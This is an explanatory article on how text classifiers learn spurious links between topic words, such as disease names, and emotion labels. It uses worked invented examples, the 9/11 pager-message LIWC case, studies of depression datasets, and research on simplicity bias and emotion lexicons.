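# Spurious correlations in text models: how topic words come to signal emotion and produce false clinical inferences

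## What does it mean for a topic word to stand in for an emotion?

A spurious correlation in a text classifier is a link between a word and a label that holds in the training data but fails in use, because the word does not express what the label names. Disease names are a typical example. If most of the people who write "Parkinson's" in the training texts are frightened or low, a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of distress. It may then give a neurologist's lecture handout the same label as a frightened patient's writing. Such errors can produce a wrong figure in a survey of public mood or a false clinical inference, which is a mistaken conclusion that a person has a symptom, a disorder or a health-related behaviour.

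The same fault occurs outside emotion detection and text models. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites image models for pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of learning the features of the disease. In text, the equivalent of the metal token is often a topic word, which indicates what the text is about but not how its writer feels.

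### From words to a label

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "distressed" and "not distressed". According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the most common way to build one is supervised learning, in which people label example texts with the correct class and an algorithm learns from these examples to label new texts. The textbook begins with logistic regression, which is simple enough that every step is visible.

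The program first turns a text into features, which are numbers such as the count of each word. Every feature has a weight. A positive weight pushes the text towards the class and a negative weight pushes it away. The program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The score z can be any number, so the program uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), to convert it to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. The program labels the text "distressed" if this value is above 0.5.

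To find good weights, the training algorithm computes a probability for a text, compares it with the label that people gave, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this over many texts. No step uses the meaning of a word. Any property of a text can be a feature, and Jurafsky and Martin's classifier for film reviews counts pronouns and exclamation marks as well as positive and negative words. A feature's weight reflects how much it helped to reproduce the training labels, whatever the reason.

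Suppose a neurologist writes, "Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells, and a tremor is often the first sign," and a patient writes, "My doctor told me in March that I have Parkinson's, and I have been terrified ever since." A distress classifier has learned a weight of 2.0 for "Parkinson's", 2.5 for "terrified", zero for every other word, and a bias of −1.5. The patient's sentence scores 2.0 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 3.0, a probability of 0.95. The neurologist's scores 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, a probability of 0.62, so the classifier wrongly labels her as distressed too. Setting the weight for "Parkinson's" to zero corrects this error by lowering her probability to 0.18, while the patient's falls to 0.73, which is still above the threshold for distress.

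Neural networks, including large language models, learn their own features instead of relying on a designer's list. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a series of logistic regression classifiers stacked on one another. Nobody can simply look up the weight of "Parkinson's" in such a stack, so it is harder to find out that the word is standing in for an emotion, but training still favors whatever reproduces the labels.

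### Four claims about one sentence

Both invented sentences are about an illness. This is a claim about the topic, and the word "Parkinson's" comes close to settling it alone.

Only the patient's sentence expresses an emotion. We can tell from the word "terrified" and the grammar that attaches it to "I". The sentence "the drug company was terrified of a lawsuit" contains the same word but doesn't express any fear of the writer's own.

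A writer's emotional state is what the writer feels at the time of writing. It is distinct from the emotion the text expresses and from the feelings the subject usually arouses in people. The patient probably does feel the emotion the sentence expresses, but a novelist could have written the same sentence in a good mood. The neurologist may have been very distressed when she wrote her flat description.

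A reader may also infer that the writer has a disorder. The patient states her own diagnosis, which is called self-disclosure, so a reader has good grounds to believe that she has Parkinson's disease. The grounds for concluding that she has an anxiety disorder are much weaker, because fear is an ordinary reaction to bad news and a reader can't tell from one sentence how long it has lasted or how it has affected her life. A reader can conclude nothing about the neurologist's health from her sentence. She is a dispassionate author, meaning someone who writes about an illness without expressing distress or claiming to have the illness.

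A classifier that gives a single label, such as "distressed" or "depressed", does not distinguish between these claims, so people reading its output can easily mistake a finding about the topic for one about the person. Sorting texts by both topic and emotional state shows where this confusion leads to errors.

| | Writer is distressed | Writer is not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **About Parkinson's disease** | "My doctor told me in March that I have Parkinson's, and I have been terrified ever since." | "Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine-producing cells, and a tremor is often the first sign." |
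| **About something else** | "The landlord's letter came on Friday and I have not stopped crying." | "The library opens at nine on Saturdays." |

A classifier for distress should separate the left column from the right. A classifier that relies on the topic separates the top row from the bottom, so it flags the neurologist and misses the tenant. The two rules give the same answers for frightened patients and library notices. If the training data consist mostly of these, a developer who tests on more of the same data will not notice which rule the model has learned.

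### When a correlation counts as spurious

Write P(label | word) for the share of texts containing a word that truly deserve the label. A correlation between a word and a label is spurious when it meets these conditions:

- P(label | word) is high in the training data, well above the share of texts that deserve the label overall.
- P(label | word) is much lower where people use the model.
- The word does not express what the label names.

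Suppose 1,000 training texts contain "Parkinson's" and 800 of the writers are distressed, so P(distressed | "Parkinson's") is 0.8. A hospital then runs a model trained on these texts over its staff bulletins and research summaries, where that probability might be 0.02. If the model relies on the 0.8 association, it has learned a shortcut, which is a decision rule based on a spurious correlation.

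Ye and colleagues characterize a spurious feature by its instability, meaning that its tie to the label tends to change when the data change. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, start from meaning instead. In their example, the word "Spielberg" predicts a favourable film review because many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews, although the name itself conveys no praise. They call a link between word and label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" leaves the review as favourable as before, whereas replacing "refreshing" with "rare" may make it less favourable. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for discovering shortcuts, which it similarly defines as surface patterns that recur across examples without being logically necessary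 for the task.

The two tests can give different results. "Terrified" names fear, but it may predict distress badly in a collection of horror-film reviews because the fear may not be the writer's. "Spielberg" names no emotion, yet using it to predict distress does no visible harm as long as the new reviews resemble the old ones. Wang and Culotta point out that spurious correlations often leave accuracy intact because the same correlations appear in both the training and the test data. The definition above requires both the drop and the lack of expressed meaning, so it is stricter than either test alone.

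Whether a word "expresses" a label is a human judgement. Wang and Culotta's two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, which came mostly from film reviews, product reviews and abusive comments. Words about illness may be harder to sort, because a topic can sometimes be real evidence about a writer. The size of a word's weight in a classifier does not show whether the word expresses the label. In Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier, the surname of the action star Steven Seagal had a larger weight towards the negative class than the word "failure".

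### Counting the errors

Suppose a distress classifier runs over 1,000 texts, of which 50 come from distressed writers. The counts, again invented, are these:

| | Truly distressed | Not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked distressed** | 40 | 95 |
| **Not marked** | 10 | 855 |

The base rate is the share of people in the population who are positive cases, meaning they are distressed, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of positive cases that the model marks as distressed, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the model wrongly marks as distressed, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of marked cases that are truly positive, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about 70% of the people this model marks as distressed are not distressed.

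Overall accuracy hides this. The model is right on 895 of the 1,000 texts, but a program that never marked anybody would be right on 950. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a pie company that searches a million tweets for the 100 that discuss its pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and finds none of them.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the 1,000 writers were distressed, the same recall and false positive rate would yield 400 correct marks and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. Developers who test on a balanced collection can therefore report a precision that falls sharply on ordinary text, where fewer writers are distressed, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. A shortcut lowers precision further by raising the false positive rate, more for some writers than for others.

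A model's overall false positive rate can look acceptable even when most of its errors fall on a small group of writers. Suppose 100 of the 950 undistressed writers mention Parkinson's disease, and the model wrongly marks 80 of them as distressed, along with 15 of the other 850. The overall false positive rate is still 10%, but it is 80% for the writers who mention Parkinson's and under 2% for everyone else. Wang and Culotta measure accuracy separately on a "minority group" of texts in which the spurious word should mislead the classifier, such as unfavourable reviews that mention Spielberg.

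### The pager messages of 11 September 2001

An early case of a neutral word being mistaken for an emotion comes from a study of pager messages. The case did not involve illness, and most of the text at issue had no human writer. In November 2009, WikiLeaks published messages sent to Americans' pagers around the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff, psychologists at the University of Mainz, used them in 2010 to chart the emotions of that day. Time's *Charting the Emotions of 9/11* describes 573,000 lines and 6.4 million words from 85,000 pagers, sent between 6:45 a.m., two hours before the first plane struck, and 12:44 a.m. the next day. The researchers removed technical codes and addressing data, which left about 29% of the material.

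They then applied Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program widely used by psychologists. According to *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, the 2001 version compares each word of a text with fixed lists, counts the matches for each emotion and gives them as a percentage of all words. LIWC's makers judged in advance which words belong to anger, sadness or anxiety, rather than having the program learn this from labelled texts.

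Sadness words stayed fairly level through the day. Anxiety words jumped at events such as the fall of the South Tower and soon subsided. Anger words rose roughly tenfold, from about 0.25% of all words at 8:45 in the morning to nearly 2.5% by the end, according to Time. The researchers suggested that this rise might help to explain acts of discrimination after the attacks and even "confrontational policy", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Anger trumped terror on 9/11*.

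Cynthia Pury, a psychologist at Clemson University who studies courage, downloaded the same messages to look for signs of it. She opened them in a spreadsheet, where she could see each message, whereas LIWC gives only totals. She told the Association for Psychological Science, for *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, that one message kept appearing. It was an automated request to reboot a machine in a certain cabinet, and it contained the word "CRITICAL". LIWC has "critical" on its anger list, presumably because people who are critical of someone disapprove of them, but in this message the word meant "urgent".

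In *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) found 16,624 instances of anger words among 280,074 text messages. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) were in nearly identical alerts that a computer sent to a single pager, which she called Pager X. Their timing distorted the results more than their number did. The first alert went out at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the computer was sending about 46 every five minutes. Meanwhile, people sent fewer and fewer messages, so the alerts made up a growing share of the total and LIWC measured rising anger. Over the whole period, the correlation between time of day and anger words per message was .84 with Pager X included and .20 without it.

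Back and his colleagues had dealt with technical codes by counting only words on LIWC's list, but the alerts contained such words, so the cleaning missed them. LIWC has no training set, so "critical" was not strictly a learned shortcut. It otherwise fits the pattern of a spurious correlation, because the word is associated with anger in the kind of writing the list's makers had in mind, but not in server messages.

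With the alerts removed, Pury still found that anger words in Americans' messages roughly doubled after the first attack, from a mean of .019 per message to .039, a statistically significant increase. The climb afterwards disappeared. The remaining correlation with time was a negligible .08, so as far as this method can show, messages stayed about as angry as they had become that morning. Some retellings overstate the correction. *Dirty*, a section of the textbook Bit by Bit, says the apparent increase in anger vanishes completely without the alerts.

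In *Automatic or the people?*, Back, Küfner and Egloff (2011) accepted the correction. In passages quoted in Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, they wrote that they had not foreseen that automatic messages would both count as anger and become more frequent as the day went on. This confound distorted the finding for anger but, they wrote, "did not affect our findings for sadness or anxiety". They added that Pury's analysis, like theirs, showed a strong increase after the first attack. The concession is fair and the defence is plausible, but Pury had searched only for the anger words, so her letter does not independently test the findings for sadness and anxiety.

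Psychologists had raised a different problem with the sadness finding before anyone knew about Pager X. Abraham Rutchick of California State University said in Pacific Standard's *An Emotional Timeline of Sept. 11, 2001* that the data suggested only that people did not immediately express explicit sadness through pagers, and could not rule out sadness as their main reaction. Steven Neuberg of Arizona State University added that grief may reduce the desire to page anyone, in which case even an accurate count of sadness words would underestimate people's sadness.

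## How does a model learn that a disease name signals distress?

A trained classifier learns the link between "Parkinson's" and distress from its examples, whereas LIWC's makers chose its anger words by hand. The examples contain the link because of how researchers chose and labelled the texts. The surest way to label a text "distressed" or "depressed" would be for a clinician to assess its writer, but that is expensive, and privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing the results. Most researchers therefore train on a proxy label, which they take from something easy to collect instead of a clinical assessment.

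### How the link enters the data

Many researchers find their texts by searching for a word. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies published after 2010, most of them on depression. Of these, 32 used Twitter data. Around 80% of the studies used non-probability sampling, meaning the researchers did not draw posts or users at random from a defined population. They typically searched for posts containing a word such as "depression" or a hashtag such as "#MentalHealth", or reused a collection that was already online.

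Suppose a developer gathers positive examples by searching for "depression" and takes negative ones from the general stream of posts. Every positive example contains the word and very few negative ones do, so P(positive label | word) is close to 1 before training begins. Even a psychiatrist's announcement of a lecture on depression is labelled positive. Developers often delete the search word before training, but the words that tend to appear with it, such as drug names, remain and preserve much of the correlation. People also use hashtags to reach an audience, so a search for "#MentalHealth" collects posts from charities, campaigners and journalists as well.

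Cao and colleagues worry mainly that a keyword search misses people who never mention mental health. They did not examine how many of the 47 models had learned a topic word, so their 80% figure shows how common the risk was, not how often it happened. Many of the models appear to have had little protection, because only 11 studies explicitly handled negation words such as "not", and another 9 used models that can take context into account. The other 27 did neither. A model that only counts words treats "depression" the same way in "I have never had depression" as in "I have depression".

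Forum membership can also serve as a proxy label, so that a post from a depression forum counts as depressed and one from a cooking or football forum counts as a control. The classes then differ in subject as much as in mood. Support forums also attract people who are not ill, such as a daughter asking about her father's tablets or a student recruiting for a survey. Their posts still receive the label "depressed", and the training algorithm has no other information about them.

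A self-disclosed diagnosis is better evidence because the writer makes the claim. *Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) examined a widely used 2015 dataset built from such disclosures. Researchers had searched Twitter for statements of a depression diagnosis, and experts had checked that the statements looked genuine. For controls, the researchers drew random accounts from Twitter's public stream and matched them to the depressed group on estimated age and gender. The dataset contained 477 users with a disclosed diagnosis and 872 controls, with up to 3,000 tweets each.

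Matching depressed users and controls on age and gender leaves other differences between the groups. Harrigian and Dredze examined the phrases that most influenced a classifier and found a disproportionate number of fan accounts for the singers Harry Styles and Demi Lovato in the depressed group, and of daily horoscopes among the controls. A classifier could gain accuracy on this collection by associating pop singers' names with depression and star signs with its absence.

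The researchers then collected later tweets from the same users and read a sample. In the group with a disclosed diagnosis, about 76% of the sampled users showed at least some evidence of depression in 2012–2015, but only 39% did in 2018–2021. Classifiers trained and tested within each period performed almost as well in the last period as in the first. Their AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random user from the diagnosis group above a random control, fell only from .71 to .68, where guessing would give .50. If the classifiers had mainly been detecting current depression, such a large drop in evidence should have lowered their AUC more.

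Harrigian and Dredze suspected that the classifiers were detecting a lasting habit of discussing personal matters in public. Users in the depressed group were unusually willing to discuss sex, family conflict and drugs there. People who announce a diagnosis on Twitter may share more than others do, which would make detecting depression "essentially, a topic-classification task".

The evidence for this reading is modest. One of the two authors did all the coding, and two other people who recoded a subsample agreed with it only moderately. The coder also saw only the 30 or so tweets per user that most raised the classifier's score. Harrigian and Dredze report strong signs of depression in about 4% of the controls in the first period, but this figure is based on just three people out of 83. They also stress that most users who disclosed a diagnosis showed clear signs of depression at the time.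 Self-disclosure is therefore a reasonable label, and the problem comes mostly from comparing disclosers with random users, who differ from them in much more than depression.

Developers can also have a large language model label each post. Even if the posts are sampled flawlessly, the labels can link disease names to distress, because the model may label a post as distressed merely because it discusses an illness. A classifier trained on those labels will reproduce the error. Testing it on more posts labelled by the same model will not expose the problem, because the test labels contain the same errors.

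### An invented corpus

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 posts by distressed people, many of them from a Parkinson's support forum, and 1,000 control posts from the general stream. If the disease name appears in 800 of the distressed posts and 20 of the control posts, then P(distressed | name) in the training data is 800/820, or 97.6%.

A health charity then runs the classifier over 10,000 posts on its own website, of which 500 come from distressed writers. The name appears in 400 of these. It also appears in 2,850 of the 9,500 other posts, because researchers, staff and fundraisers write about the disease too. P(distressed | name) is now 400/3,250, or 12.3%.

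Distressed writers still name the disease in 80% of their posts, but distressed posts make up 5% of the total instead of half, and 30% of undistressed posts name the disease instead of 2%. The lower base rate alone would reduce the probability of distress to 67.8%. The rest of the drop, to 12.3%, comes from calm posts about Parkinson's, which the developer hardly sampled. The name is still weak evidence of distress on this website, since 12.3% is above the 5% base rate, but it was much stronger evidence in the training data.

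The second cue in this example, the phrase "I can't cope", does express distress. It occurs in 30% of distressed posts and 1% of other posts, both in training and on the charity's website. We assume that the two cues are independent within each class, so distressed writers use the phrase equally often whether or not they name the disease, and the same is true of other writers.

A neurologist's post contains the name but not the phrase. In the training data, 70% of the 800 distressed posts with the name lack the phrase, which makes 560. Of the 20 control posts with the name, 99% lack it, or 19.8 on average. Her probability of distress is

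560 / (560 + 19.8) = 96.6%

On the website the same calculation gives 280 distressed posts and 2,821.5 others, and her probability is

280 / (280 + 2,821.5) = 9.0%

The other combinations of cues work out as follows.

| Post contains | Example | Probability of distress on training statistics | Probability of distress in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, no phrase | A neurologist's summary | 96.6% | 9.0% |
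| Name and phrase | A frightened patient | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| Phrase, no name | A tenant facing eviction | 86.0% | 31.1% |
| Neither | Library opening hours | 12.6% | 1.1% |

Based on its training statistics, the classifier gives the neurologist a higher distress score than the tenant who writes "I can't cope", even though the tenant is more than three times as likely to be distressed on the charity's website. The neurologist's score is correct for the training data, where 96.6% of posts like hers came from distressed people.

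### Why training favours the topic word

A training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the labels. In logistic regression, each step shifts a weight in proportion to a sum over all the training texts:

push on the weight = Σ (y − p) · x

Here y is the label (1 for distressed, 0 for not), p is the model's current probability, and x is 1 if the text contains the feature and 0 otherwise.

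If all the weights start at zero, every post begins with p = 0.5. Each of the 800 distressed posts with the disease name pushes the name's weight up by 0.5, and each of the 20 control posts with the name pushes it down by 0.5, for a net total of 390. "I can't cope" appears in 300 distressed posts and 10 control posts, for a net total of 145, so the first step moves the name's weight 2.7 times as far. The phrase is almost as reliable as the name, since 300 of the 310 posts that contain it, or 96.8%, are distressed. The name's weight grows faster because the name appears in more posts, so changing its weight lowers the loss on many examples at once.

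The name is also easy for a model to detect because it is one word with one usual spelling, whereas people express despair in many ways, sometimes without any emotion word.

Once a model has learned to rely on one feature, it learns others more slowly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that examples a model already gets right produce very small adjustments, so they do little to make it learn more features. In the invented corpus, 240 of the 300 distressed posts with the phrase also contain the disease name. Once the model has fitted the name alone, it gives those 240 posts a 97.6% probability of distress, and the total push on the phrase's weight drops from 145 to about 54.

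With enough training, logistic regression learns the right weight for the phrase, which is the real cue, but gives the disease name far too much weight. Its weights settle at about 3.7 for the phrase and 5.3 for the name, while the correct weights for the charity's website would be 3.7 and 2.2.

Frequent cues also have large effects in trained neural networks. *UNMASK* includes tests on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Many models take a shortcut and answer "follows" when the sentences share words. Three versions of this cue occurred in 26% to 89% of the training pairs. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 percentage points, the largest effects of any shortcut tested.

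### Simplicity bias

A neural network could in principle do better than logistic regression, because it can learn that "terrified" matters when it describes "I" but not when it describes a drug company. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules even when better complex ones exist, gives reason to doubt that it will. In the experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), each feature was enough on its own to predict the label, but the networks relied only on the simplest one, regardless of their architecture.

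*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) qualifies that result by showing that networks also retain complex features when a simple feature predicts the label for only some groups of examples. A disease name that appears in 80% of distressed posts is one such simple feature, because the network still needs other features to classify the remaining 20%.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed this process mathematically for a small network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone, much as "terrified" is uninformative until one knows who was terrified. A third input has nothing to do with the correct rule but agrees with the label in most examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. It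 soon gets most examples right by a wide margin, which slows all further learning and keeps the network from learning the real rule. The network ends up almost always right when the third input agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it does not. This happens even with enough examples for the network to learn the real rule if the third input were absent.

The proof covers only an extreme case, in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but never unlearns the shortcut. In the invented corpus, exceptions make up a constant 11% of the 2,000 posts (200 distressed posts without the name and 20 controls with it). The preliminary result is therefore more relevant here, though findings from a toy problem may not carry over to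 real text.

The training algorithm matters too. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same step size to every weight, but developers of language models mostly use Adam, which adapts the step size to each weight. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Adam is less prone to simplicity bias than SGD. On benchmarks with known spurious correlations, including two text datasets, networks trained with Adam were more accurate than those trained with SGD on the groups of examples that each handled worst. Results for SGD may therefore overstate the problem in language models. But no algorithm can make up for leaving calm writers out of the training data.

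Researchers also disagree about whether simplicity is the right explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for closer study of how models learn during training, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, which tend to be simple. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network fits a spurious feature first when it is common in the data and stronger than the real one. A disease name in a support-forum corpus is simple, frequent and strongly tied to the label, so under any of these explanations a model would probably learn to treat it as a sign of distress.

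More data can help, but only under a condition that this kind of corpus fails to meet. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The learner picks the model p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the model's inaccuracy costs. When N is small, a simple and rough rule wins because it is short. As N grows, accuracy counts for more, and at some point a longer but more accurate rule takes over. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours, and the networks changed features in the order that the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that with still more data a network may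 take up complex cues to where each example came from, which again fail elsewhere.

A model switches to a reliable feature only if that feature is more accurate in the training data. In the invented corpus, the disease name alone classifies 89% of the training posts correctly, compared with 64.5% for "I can't cope". If a developer gathered a million more posts in the same way, training would still favor the name.

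### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reach the same conclusion about extra data from a claim about language. They argue that understanding a sentence means combining many pieces, each of which says little on its own. In a task that truly tests understanding, no single word should therefore give any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

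P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word

"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" (Gardner et al., 2021) defines a competency problem as a task in which no single word should predict the label by itself. By this standard, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a favourable film review, because "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

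To show how real datasets depart from the standard, they model the collection of data as a process of discarding. A person draws examples from an unbiased pool. Whenever an example contains a certain word and has the negative label, the person throws it away with probability r and draws again. Examples with the word were evenly split at the start, so for each positive one that stays in, 1 − r negative ones do. This gives

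P(positive | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The probability is 0.5 when r = 0 and rises to 1 as r rises to 1. The 97.6% in the invented corpus corresponds to r = 0.975. The developer discarded no posts, but she drew her controls from places where few people discuss Parkinson's. This had the same effect as starting with equal numbers of distressed and undistressed posts that named the disease, then discarding 39 of every 40 undistressed ones.

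The number of examples does not appear in the formula, so more data from the same process leaves the bias as it was. It only makes small biases easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use a standard test, in which a word that occurs n times and goes with the positive label in a proportion p̂ of cases gets the score

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

A word with a proportion of 0.52 scores 0.4 if it occurs 100 times, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, it scores 4, which is very unlikely to be chance. Employing more people to write or label the examples helps if their biases differ, but not if they all search for the same keyword.

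Models learn these word-level links. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. For each label, they compared the words with the strongest and weakest statistical ties to it. The model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

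The competency standard is too broad to define what a distress classifier should ignore. In the invented corpus, the disease name scores 27 on the test and "I can't cope" scores 16. Both scores are far beyond chance, but only the phrase expresses distress. Gardner and colleagues themselves grant that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that some features that fail the standard, such as negation, are needed to get the label right. The test can produce a list of suspicious words, but somebody still has to judge which of them express the label.

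### What pretraining supplies

A language model can learn to associate a disease name with distress without seeing any labelled posts. In pretraining, it learns to predict missing or upcoming words across a vast body of text. If people who write about Parkinson's often write about fear, the model will predict better if it gives fearful words a higher probability near the name. The model then already has the association when someone asks it whether a writer is distressed.

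In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) found that irrelevant words can sway a model that nobody has trained to identify diseases. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases whose diagnosis does not depend on the patient's sex. When they swapped one gender word and left the clinical evidence unchanged, the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension. This sensitivity must come from the model's general training, since it had no other. However, the study swapped gender words, not topic words, and a changed answer does not show what the model associates with either word.

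Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples for a particular task, can leave an association from pretraining in place. *LEVI* (2024) shows that, in a simplified model, a weight on a spurious feature survives fine-tuning on data that lack the feature. If no post in the new data mentions Parkinson's, for example, x is always 0 for that word in the formula for the push on a weight, so the push is 0 and the weight stays where pretraining left it.

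Pretraining can also help. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that learning to fill in hidden words makes a model less dependent on spurious features. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied tasks that involve comparing two sentences and traced this advantage to pretrained models' ability to generalise from the few training examples that break the spurious pattern. Where such counterexamples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. In the invented corpus, the counterexamples that could protect the neurologist are the 20 control posts that name the disease, which make up only 1% of the data.

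### Model size and confident errors

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether larger models avoid relying on such correlations, or at least show uncertainty when they do. To control the strength of the correlation, they invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability ρ (rho), a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained language models on half of the people, taught the models to answer questions about some of these people, and kept others back for testing.

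Wang and colleagues also trained the models to answer "I don't know" when asked about a stranger. As ρ rose, the models gave this answer less often and became less accurate about the people they had learned about. The decline was the same in models with 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) and models with 1 billion. The researchers also tried five ways of catching false answers, most of them based on signs of uncertainty in the model's output. These worked worse as ρ rose, because the models gave high-confidence false answers that fitted the surname.

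Mathematical analysis suggests that spurious correlations are hard to avoid. In a simplified setting, any model that generalises will learn a strong correlation and apply it confidently to cases it has never seen. A model that only memorised its training examples would avoid these errors but be useless on new cases.

Wang and colleagues then put factual questions to four existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. They estimated how strongly the things named in a question and in the model's answer are associated by checking how often they appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When these things appeared together more often, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because things that often appear together may also be truly related. The comparison of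 model sizes stopped at 1 billion parameters, far below the largest commercial models. All of the tests concerned facts about people and things, so they apply to emotion only by analogy.

If the analogy holds, acting only on confident predictions won't eliminate errors about dispassionate authors. With a 90% cut-off, the classifier trained on the invented corpus would still flag the neurologist as distressed, at 96.6%, and miss the tenant who can't cope, at 86.0%.

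## Do emotion classifiers read feelings into neutral text about illness?

The simplest emotion classifiers use an emotion lexicon, a list that assigns feelings to words in advance, rather than learning from examples. LIWC, the program that counted automated server alerts as anger, uses lists of this kind. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, which Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney built with crowd workers, links English words to eight basic emotions, including fear and sadness, and to positive or negative sentiment. If the lexicon links "disease" to fear, the word adds a point to the fear score of both a neurologist's handout and a patient's diary.

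Mohammad and Turney built their lexicon to record the emotions that words evoke, not what a writer feels. A program that relies on such a lexicon will therefore tend to attribute emotion to a dispassionate writer when the words for her subject are in it.

### Words alone and words in sentences

The effect of a fixed entry is easy to see in VADER, a word list with some added rules that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, Narayanan Venkit and Wilson (2021) inserted five clinical terms (autism spectrum disorder, attention deficit disorder, depression, hearing loss and visual impairment) into short neutral sentences. The sentences about a child's parents, a person at school, a student and a neighbour's butterfly garden each had an average score of −0.31. The sentence about having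 a friend with the condition scored 0.15.

When ordinary adjectives such as "tall" replaced the clinical terms, the first four sentences scored 0.03 and the one about a friend scored 0.51. VADER evidently adds nearly half a point for "friend", subtracts about a third of a point for the condition, and ignores the rest of the sentence. "Depression" and "attention deficit disorder" lowered the scores most. A negative entry for "depression" is understandable because the word also means a low mood, but the entry lowers the score of a sentence about a student with the diagnosis regardless of how she feels.

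Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, measured how much the feeling people associate with a word changes when they see it in a sentence. University students rated 50 English words, first alone and later in two sentences, with at least eight other trials in between. Each time, they chose "positive", "negative", "both" or "neither" and used a wheel to mark the emotions they associated with the word. In 56.8% of 1,617 comparisons, a student's rating of a word in a sentence differed from their rating of it alone.

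Some of the changes in rating were ordinary inconsistency. The researchers included four control words in sentences written to preserve the words' usual feeling, and the ratings for these still changed in 19.9% of comparisons. Context also tended to resolve mixed ratings. When students had rated a word alone as both positive and negative, they kept that rating in only 13.9% of comparisons, switching to "positive" in 39.2% and to "negative" in 34.9%. No single lexicon entry could have been right for most of these uses.

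Öhman and Mohammad chose the words to test sensitivity to context, so the 56.8% is not an estimate for English as a whole, and ratings of a disease's name may well be more stable. In earlier ratings that helped them choose the words, every annotator judged "depressed" to be negative. But even a stable rating does not show what a writer feels, because the students were instructed to rate the word, not the mood of the sentence, and to count emotions that the word merely evokes. Their ratings in context therefore still describe the word's associations.

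### Topics in emotion datasets

A neural network can use the rest of the sentence, but it can also learn links between topics and emotions from its training texts. Wegge and Klinger (2023), in *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification*, looked for such links in six collections. They illustrate their hypothesis with the sentence "I organized the service for my aunt's funeral." Its writer may well be proud, but a classifier that has seen funerals mostly in sad texts might label it "sadness". They do not report running a classifier on this sentence.

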